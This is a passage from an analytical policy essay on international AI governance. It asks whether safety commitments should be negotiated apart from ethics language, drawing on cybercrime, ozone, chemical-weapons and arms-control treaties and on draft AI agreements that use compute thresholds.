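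Some delegations also wanted to make it a crime to spread racist propaganda online. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the idea had "significant support", but others raised "strong concern" about freedom of expression and the drafting committee could not reach consensus. It passed the matter to another committee, which was to consider a separate protocol. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly recommended starting work on one immediately. Governments adopted the protocol in November 2002 and opened it for signature in January 2003.

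The Additional Protocol requires its parties to punish the distribution of racist and xenophobic material through computer systems, racist threats and insults, and the denial of genocide. Its drafters tried to address the free-speech objection in the text itself. The Council of Europe's commentary starts from European case law, which protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" but lets states restrict expression that violates the rights of others. The offence of distributing racist material excludes private messages and unintentional acts. If material promotes discrimination without hatred or violence, a state can use civil or administrative remedies instead of criminal ones. A state whose free-speech principles rule out even those remedies can enter a reservation and do nothing about such material.

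These exceptions were too narrow for the United States, whose constitution protects most hateful speech unless it amounts to a threat or incitement of imminent lawless action. American officials took part in the protocol talks despite their doubts. The US Department of Justice's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* records that the United States then told the Council of Europe it would not join because it considered the final text inconsistent with its constitutional guarantees. The United States ratified the main convention in 2006.

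#### What the party counts show

The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* currently lists 84 parties. The latest, Kazakhstan, acceded on 14 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. The protocol figures below come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

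| Text | Opened for signature | Parties | Signed, not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cybercrime | November 2001 | 84 (October 2026) | 2 |
| First Protocol, on racism and xenophobia | January 2003 | 38 (June 2026) | 9 |
| Second Protocol, on electronic evidence | May 2022 | 4 (June 2026) | 48 |

On these figures, 46 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Brazil, accept the convention but not its protocol on racism. This is the best evidence that separating disputed matters works, since at least the United States, and perhaps many others, would have stayed out of a convention that included the racism offences.

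But the offences would probably not have driven all 46 states away from the convention. Brazil has long punished racism as a crime, and contributed to a Council of Europe study of good practice under the protocol without being a party to it. Austria, Belgium and Estonia signed the protocol in January 2003 and still have not ratified it, according to treaty records kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Some governments probably object to the protocol, and others have never made time for it. If the offences had been part of the convention, many in the second group might have accepted them along with the rest.

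General reluctance to join protocols is a less likely explanation for the First Protocol's slow uptake, because states signed the Second Protocol much faster. Fifty-two states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, signed the Second Protocol in four years, while 47 have signed or joined the First in more than twenty. Few states have ratified the Second Protocol so far, so the comparison shows interest more than commitment.

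#### What the split cost

The states that wanted racist material off the internet most needed the United States as a partner, but it did not join the protocol. As the US Department of Justice pointed out, a country outside the protocol has no duty to help others investigate the acts the protocol prohibits. Europe had already run into this problem in 2000, when a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from online auctions of Nazi memorabilia. The next year a federal judge in California ruled that American courts could not enforce the order because of the First Amendment, although an appeals court later threw out the case on other grounds. The protocol did not resolve this conflict. As in the payoff example, the second text was worth less to its members without state A.

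The convention still contains a good deal about values. It covers child pornography, a content offence like racist propaganda, because states agreed about it. Article 15 requires parties to protect human rights and liberties, including privacy, when they use the convention's investigative powers. The drafters removed one matter they could not agree on and kept the ethics language they shared. For AI, this suggests a more modest option than decoupling. Negotiators could move into a separate agreement only the particular clause that would keep a state from signing.

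### The UN's civilian and military tracks

The United Nations has applied the technique to AI by separating civilian from military uses. Resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, limits both to civilian AI. Military AI has its own resolutions, beginning with the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* of December 2024, and states discuss autonomous weapons in another forum.

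The exclusion of military AI grew stronger during the negotiations. A second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) merely described an earlier text, the Global Digital Compact, as dealing with the non-military domain. By 24 June, the UN General Assembly draft stated that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The version of 17 July also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and this wording survived almost unchanged in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The June wording described what the resolution was about, whereas the final wording gives any government grounds to object if the Panel's scientists take up a military question.

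#### Approval of the panel

Leaving out an issue brings in a reluctant state only if that issue is its reason for staying out. The exclusion of military AI did not secure US support when the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, although US allies in Europe voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The United States objected over the UN's mandate, and the exclusion did not address that objection.

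Other governments supported the panel but wanted different things from it. According to the United Nations record, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while the European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom asked the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

The resolution also separates evidence from advice. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Tanner and colleagues write that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations when they presented the first report in July 2026, saying that doing so would politicize the evidence.

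#### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The main product was a summary written by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the summary has less political weight because states did not negotiate it.

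UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest from the UN's technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that states weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
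- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four is about testing or controlling advanced systems, even though "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's themes. The written submissions may explain why. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So the UN's civilian track kept the ethics language but included little about safety. Supporters of a separate safety agreement could cite this as a reason to negotiate elsewhere. But the ranking also suggests that most governments would want something in return for signing such an agreement, as C does in case 2.

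#### The disputes over wording that remained

The split left safety and ethics together on the civilian side, so the argument over ethics language continued there. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the national statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the statements of Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights.

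The EJIL: Talk! analysis correctly concludes that a rights-based approach divides countries, but a state's silence on human rights is weak evidence that it opposes that approach. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has human rights in its title. Uruguay used the phrase in its own statement although it belongs to the Group of 77, whose joint statement left it out. A bloc of more than 130 states tends to say only what all its members will accept. According to the analysis, there is more hope for now of commitments on universal access to AI, the theme that recurred most often.

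Without a negotiated text, anyone can describe the outcome in the words they prefer. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, attributes this call to the Dialogue itself, although the states there adopted no such statement. The article also reports that participants wanted a shift from "abstract ethics" to implementation, and mentions human rights in passing.

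Military AI also came back into the discussion. In his opening speech, Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons. A civil society report, summarized in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, recommended that the co-chairs include bans on lethal-force applications and on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. Military uses are hard to keep out of the discussion when the technology is general. A developer tests a model before anyone knows all its users, and a finding that it can break into computer networks matters as much to an army as to a bank.

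### Whether the second track is where matters go to be forgotten

Critics object that governments use a separate agreement to drop a subject politely. Once the main agreement is in force, states that never wanted the second one have no reason to help with it, and its supporters have lost their leverage. The UN's work on racism is a good example. In 2017 the Human Rights Council called for negotiations on a protocol criminalizing racist acts, to be added to the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. The committee responsible adopted a list of issues and possible elements at its tenth session, according to a Council document. At its thirteenth session, legal experts were still advising it on the structure and scope of a draft, according to another Council report.

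The cybercrime protocol did better, since its drafters had a text ready for signature fourteen months after the convention. They had a mandate with a defined task and a finished treaty to build on. Problems arose later, when governments had to join.

Defenders reply that the protocol is still gaining members. The Council of Europe's *Countering online xenophobia and racism* presents it as increasingly relevant and stresses the flexibility it gives to states with strong free-speech traditions. The protocol had 35 parties in December 2023 and has since gained three. Benin and Rwanda joined the convention and the protocol on the same day, and Malta ratified the protocol in 2025, more than 22 years after signing it. But growth is slow. Of the fourteen states the Council of Europe listed in June 2026 as recent accessions to the convention, only Benin and Rwanda also joined the protocol.

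Their better argument is that without the protocol, states would probably have had no common rule on racist propaganda, because the drafting committee could not agree to cover it in the convention. Now 38 states have binding duties and a basis for helping one another. Those duties are worth having even if the United States never joins.

This argument is weaker for AI if the second text only makes a declaration or sets up a forum. The Global Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. If a state dropped its demand for "equitable access" from a safety agreement in return for a place in such a forum, the discussion might end within the year. To protect itself, the state could refuse to sign the safety agreement until the second text has a deadline, a budget and its own secretariat. It could also insist that both texts take effect together, but the states that wanted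 to separate them may then lose interest in doing so.

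## The case for promising only narrow, measurable acts

A commitment with a narrow technical scope does not need a value-laden term, whereas deliberate ambiguity keeps the term in the text and a separate track moves it to a different document. States promise an act that an outsider can identify without sharing their view of what is fair, such as reporting every AI training run above a certain size. Governments that disagree about what makes AI "inclusive" can still agree on whether a laboratory filed its report.

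Promising only narrow, measurable acts follows Sunstein's advice to prefer the particular to the abstract, and it meets Stix and Maas's demand for a concrete policy. A breach is also easier to prove when the text contains a number instead of an adjective.

### Lists, thresholds and tests

Drafters can define the scope of a promise with a list, a measured threshold or a test. A list names the things the promise covers, such as particular chemicals or training methods. It is easy to apply but misses anything the drafters left out. A threshold covers everything above a number, including things nobody had thought of, but it works only while the number remains a good indicator of danger. A test covers whatever produces a specified result, for example any AI model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It measures the danger most directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

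Even an exact threshold needs a measurement that both sides trust. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the local rock, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

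### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol (1987) requires states to cut their production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its annexes name each substance and give it an ozone-depleting potential, which compares its effect with that of the same mass of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration. For each group of substances, a state works out a "calculated level":

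calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each substance × its ozone-depleting potential)

A country that produces 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 (potential 0.6) has a calculated level of 160. The limits apply to this figure, so the Protocol combines a list with a threshold.

The parties can tighten the limits without a new treaty. The current text of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the procedure. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus at the meeting, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries with special status under the Protocol and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official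 notice.

Adding a substance is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To control hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, the parties had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016. An AI agreement built the same way could lower a compute threshold within about a year but would need new ratifications to cover a different kind of system.

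The Protocol does contain ethical language. Its preamble refers to controlling emissions "equitably", and UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists articles on the special situation of developing countries, a financial mechanism and technology transfer. The original text, published by UNEP, required the two-thirds voting majority to represent at least half of total consumption, which favoured the big industrial users. That rule has since changed. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries. The Protocol therefore shows that states can write controls that do not depend on the meaning of "equitably", but it is weaker evidence that they can get wide membership without funding for developing countries.

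### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless a party intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose, according to the definitions published by the OPCW, which implements the convention. Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion. The convention also lists some chemicals in schedules, but these only identify chemicals for verification, which includes declarations and inspections, and the ban doesn't depend on them. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule because water companies use it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in shells.

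The novichoks, a family of nerve agents, show why the general ban was necessary. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, records that the schedules stayed unchanged from April 1997 to June 2020, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had investigated these agents. In March 2018 someone used one in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. A second incident a few months later killed someone. The agent was not on any schedule, so a treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered it. It was still a chemical weapon under the general ban, although routine verification of scheduled chemicals had not covered it.

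States had to bargain to update the list. In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. It did not recommend a rival Russian proposal, which, according to Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, included two families of chemicals that the United States had researched as warfare agents during the Cold War. Russia dropped its objection to listing the novichoks after other states accepted additions it wanted, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The parties approved the changes in November 2019, and they were due to take effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

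The parties never had to agree on who had poisoned Skripal. The amended annex describes families of chemicals and, as Kelle points out, does not even identify the new entries as novichoks. Russia and Britain could accept the same descriptions while accusing each other. This is a good argument for technical wording. But in August 2020, two months after the update, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that resembled the new entries but was not on the list.

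The general ban fills such gaps but brings back the need for judgement. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. States argued for years about whether police could use such drugs this way. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying them was not a law enforcement purpose.

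### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to write an AI commitment in this style. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably be catastrophic. Their draft would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until states know how to proceed safely.

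The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for this, so the draft includes a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the agreed limits is trying to build ASI. This allows a measurement to establish the developer's purpose, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a party's purpose determines whether a substance is a weapon.

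| Limit | What it applies to | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | A training run | Prohibited |
| 10²³ operations | Further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| 10²² operations | Any training run | Needs a report, approval and monitoring |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or networked together | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

An operation is one arithmetic step on floating-point numbers. An H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The separate limit on further training exists because developers have already published many powerful models. Governments can't recall these models, but they can try to prevent major upgrades to them.

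The chip limit supports the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, the chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

The drafters chose numerical caps to avoid disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The operations used in training are fairly easy to count. The drafters set the cap slightly below the level of the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about three times the cap. They left this margin because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better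 methods get more out of each operation.

The verification duties are detailed:

- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state moves all chip clusters above the limit into declared facilities and registers them. It updates the register every 90 days.
- Before a training run above 10²² operations, the state reports the code, the data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
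- States give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer and wait for approval from a new technical body.
- Inspectors stay at declared facilities or monitor them by other means, such as cameras and power readings, to check what the chips are doing.
- A state opens a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. No state has to accept more than 20 of these a year.

The last duty has a weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by relying on national intelligence services and whistleblowers. States would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, a less neutral duty than counting chips. A government that objects to human rights wording might well object to this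 duty too.

Numerical limits are also not enough on their own. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. Like the general ban on chemical weapons, this clause is meant to cover what the measurable limits miss.

### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes the main duty depend on an assessment of risk. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but would have to submit to audits during development. The auditors would include government AI safety institutes with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes judged that a model posed an "unacceptable risk", states would have to make sure its development paused.

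The proposal leaves the institutes to set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found little agreement among earlier proposals. Miotti and Wasil had suggested 10²¹ operations, Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest. Counting operations is a technical task, but choosing the limit also involves deciding how much risk to accept and how much useful AI to give up.

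A treaty based on assessment could allow a large but harmless model that a fixed cap would forbid without an exemption. Its weakness is the quality of the tests. Small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and the UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The review discusses Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is different from helping a novice build a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

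When test results are unclear, a developer can continue if governments have to show danger, but must stop if developers have to show safety. The conditional treaty takes the stricter approach, because the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made a similar judgement more precise, with a goal for new reactors of a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes demand proof that AI risks stay below set levels, but there is no accepted method yet for calculating the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

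### How a limit ends

A cap on training also needs some way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap like the one in the superintelligence draft, with China and the NATO countries as signatories, and asks what should happen before they raise it. Finke surveyed eight comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified what achievement would end it. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave.

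Finke rates possible conditions partly by accuracy (how well they track whether the danger has passed) and by verifiability. The two tend to conflict. Anyone can check whether a fixed term has run out, but its expiry doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a more accurate sign but harder to verify. A period without AI incidents seems easy to verify, although this depends on how the text defines an incident. Such a period under the cap would also be poor evidence of what would happen without it.

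The recommended term is five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large AI data centre so far took to build. The superintelligence draft is much stricter, with no expiry date and a year's notice of withdrawal, and it makes a departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters.

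Finke also argues that the parties cannot leave values out entirely, because to judge whether the danger has passed, they must agree on the reason for the limit as well as the limit itself. Suppose one government accepts a cap because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears mass unemployment. Both can obey the same cap for years. If researchers then find a reliable way to control advanced systems, the first government will want to lift the cap and the second will not. An incompletely theorized agreement is therefore harder to end by consent than to enter. The parties still have to settle the question, though a five-year term gives them time to do so.

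### Terms that remain judgements

All three proposals combine technical provisions with terms that somebody has to interpret.

| Proposal | What an outsider can check | What remains a judgement | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Operations, chips, deadlines | Research that would "materially advance" toward ASI; "worrisome" capabilities; activities "deemed safe" | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
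| Scholefield and colleagues | Whether a run exceeds the threshold, once it exists; whether audits took place | "Unacceptable" risk; a sufficient "safety culture" | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors |
| Finke | The five-year term, the notice period | Adequate "preparedness"; "extraordinary events" | The parties together; for withdrawal, the state that leaves |

Engineers from rival countries could probably agree on whether a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, and therefore on whether it "materially" advances the field. Agreeing on whether a risk is "unacceptable" is harder because it also depends on values. Two experts who both put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand may still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

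The drafters mostly handle this by naming who decides, which raises a dispute about fairness in another form. Developing countries that ask for "inclusive" governance would have the same complaint about a council of two, even if the agreement never used the word.

### Arms agreements between rivals

The best argument for narrow commitments is that governments with opposed political systems have kept them for decades without professing shared values. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side to defend two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The treaty does not mention democracy, human rights or socialism. It remained in force through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the arms build-up of the 1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

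Precise wording also helped expose a violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government denied for years that it was an early-warning radar, but in 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the site. If the treaty had only required states to deploy radars "responsibly", the Americans would have found it much harder to show a breach.

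The two governments did, however, share a fear of nuclear war, and the treaty's preamble begins with the devastation it would bring to all mankind. The superintelligence draft opens with a similar warning of "the deaths of all people", but neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed that forecast. Finke assumes that signatories would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a statement signed by leading AI figures from both countries, though their signatures do not commit their governments.

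The treaty ended when one side's reasons changed. The United States withdrew in 2002, after George W. Bush had argued that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Verification was also easier than it would be for AI. Satellites could find radars and missile sites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are running an old model or training a prohibited one. The superintelligence draft therefore calls for on-site inspectors to check the chips. Neither side had to accept on-site inspectors in 1972.

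## The case for keeping safety and ethics in one text

Even a treaty that only counts chips reflects its drafters' choices about whom to protect and from which harms. Opponents of separating safety from ethics start from this point. They include UN human rights officials, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and scholars who want a broad concept of AI safety. Between them they make three independent arguments: "safe" is itself a value judgement, states that suffer from AI without building it won't join a text that ignores them, and courts and citizens can invoke wording about rights.

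### "Safe" as a value judgement

Calling an AI system safe means judging that its remaining risks are acceptable. Somebody has to decide which harms count, whose harms count and how much risk is too much. Better measurement does not settle these questions. Engineers could agree completely about the dangers of two AI systems that help run power grids and still disagree about whether those dangers are acceptable.

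expected deaths per year = people exposed × yearly risk to each person

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 million | 1 million |
| Yearly risk of death for each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Risk for one person over 50 years | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 200 |

Under a treaty that limits only expected deaths, A and B are equally safe. But each of the million people exposed to B runs 100 times the risk of someone exposed to A, and they could all belong to a single region or minority. A treaty that capped everyone's yearly risk at one in 100,000 would allow A and prohibit B, although each kills 100 people a year on average. Drafters who count only total deaths therefore take a position on fairness, even if they don't mention it, and so do drafters who cap individual risk. If a regulator could save 60 people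 under A or 50 under B for the same money, the cap would favour spending it on B.

Regulators already make this choice in other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and a one-in-10,000 risk as roughly the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate. By that guidance, system A's risk is broadly acceptable and system B's is at the limit.

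Which harms count as safety problems is just as unsettled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Their definition covers bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism and loss of control. They defend it against two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. One of their reasons is that the harms often have common causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained them. They also argue that a narrow definition keeps some experts out of political discussions and lets developers profess concern for safety while resisting regulation.

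UNESCO takes a similar view. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence describes safety risks simply as "unwanted harms" and gives safety the same standing as fairness, privacy and sustainability in its list of principles.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are writing about an academic field, though, not a treaty. If a field ignores bias, there may be nobody left working on it, but states can ban chemical weapons without implying that landmines are harmless. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also doesn't cover much ethics language. When the Group of 77 asks for computing power and training, it is mostly asking for a share of the benefits, and missing out on them is not obviously a harm that an AI system has caused.

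Decouplers can accept that "safe" involves values and still argue that people with different values agree about the worst outcomes, much as Sunstein's judges agree on a result without agreeing on the reason. If all eight billion people faced a yearly risk of one in 10,000 of being killed by AI, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, which would violate both a limit on total deaths and a cap on individual risk. This argument is stronger for extinction or a global pandemic than for a cyberattack on hospitals or power stations, where the damage depends on where people live and what backup they have.

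They can also point out that an inspector could use a numerical cap on individual risk to decide whether to allow system B, but could not decide by using the word "equitable". The people exposed to B would therefore gain more from a cap that reflects a view about fairness than from adding that word to the treaty. This seems the better reply, but it narrows what decoupling can mean, because the drafters would still have to argue about fairness to choose the number.

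### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and bears on whether safety and ethics are separate subjects. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried that tying AI safety to existential risk would put off researchers who come to the field for other reasons, mislead the public, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. The papers addressed eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors a system makes when its data are messy or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the concept of AI safety should be pluralistic, but insist that existential risk remains an important subject.

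The paper's search method partly explains its result. The search used the stems "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in papers about noisy data. It closed in November 2023 and, as the paper acknowledges, left out most preprints and the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety. The breadth it found is also mainly technical, so it is better support for a treaty that covers many kinds of malfunction than for one that mentions equality.

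Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if all its matching keywords came from that field's list. Only 9.5% of papers had keywords from both lists. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

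| Measure | Observed | With labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within the same category | 83.1% | Significantly lower |
| Safety-ethics pairs connected within five co-author steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety-ethics paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first two rows are good evidence of a divide, but the last two are weaker. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, but the figures are nearly as high when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between the fields. Dividing researchers into two camps is also too simple, because 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both lists across their papers.

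Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints keep AI ethics and safety research apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system, and some diplomats make a similar complaint about treaty wording. Roytburg and Miller think the two programmes complement each other and propose joint tests, such as one that checks a model for both resistance to manipulation and fairness between groups.

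None of this shows whether states need one text or two. Co-authorship records don't cover governments, and Washington's objection to "equity" does not stem from how rarely its safety experts publish with ethicists. The divide could matter indirectly, since governments ask researchers for advice and may get two incompatible drafts. Roytburg and Miller believe this is already happening, and criticize landmark international safety reports for largely neglecting bias and fairness. The criticism seems overstated, since the report they cite, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, has a section on bias and others on privacy, the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. However, scientists wrote that report and did not need every government to accept its wording.

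### States that bear harms without building models

Most countries will never have a company that trains the most capable AI models. Their citizens still label data for low pay, receive AI-written scams and use medical software that developers tested on other populations. These countries would get most of the benefit of an agreement about training runs and chips without signing it. If the United States and China refrain from building a dangerous system, Malawi is safer whether or not it has signed. Signing would bring duties, such as declaring data centres and restricting the resale of chips, so these countries' governments have reason to ask for something in return.

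The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) is the strongest precedent for combining safety commitments with concessions in one text. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its parties to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every state joined. Similarly, a fund brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

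Decouplers can answer that these benefits were specific, while the word "inclusive" in a preamble provides none. They can add that a first agreement needs few members, because so much of the world's computing power is in two countries, and that negotiators can put the benefits in a second text. The nuclear example also shows that a promise in the main text may go unfulfilled, since states without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about the slow pace of disarmament.

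This answer is stronger for some duties than for others. A system for reporting AI incidents or tracing smuggled chips would need many developing countries to take part, and some may not if the text leaves out their concerns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry about resistance applies to governments too. A minister who thinks extinction is far-fetched might still support testing that also covers fraud and faulty medical advice.

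If one text covers both safety and ethics, one subject may crowd out the other. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the February 2025 summit declaration for moving away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and work. They have reasons for thinking safety dominated earlier summits, but to a supporter of a separate safety agreement, their welcome confirms the fear that ethics will crowd safety out of a joint text.

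### Rights that people can invoke

UN human rights officials regard human rights as law that states have already accepted, rather than as one contestable value among many. They therefore see human rights law as the most settled wording available. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. She also wanted governments to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law.

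A Dutch case shows how such wording can be used to challenge a government system. The government's SyRI system combined state records to flag people who might commit benefit fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Campaigners sued, and Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief supporting them. In February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A compute threshold would not have helped the people SyRI flagged, because the system was far below one.

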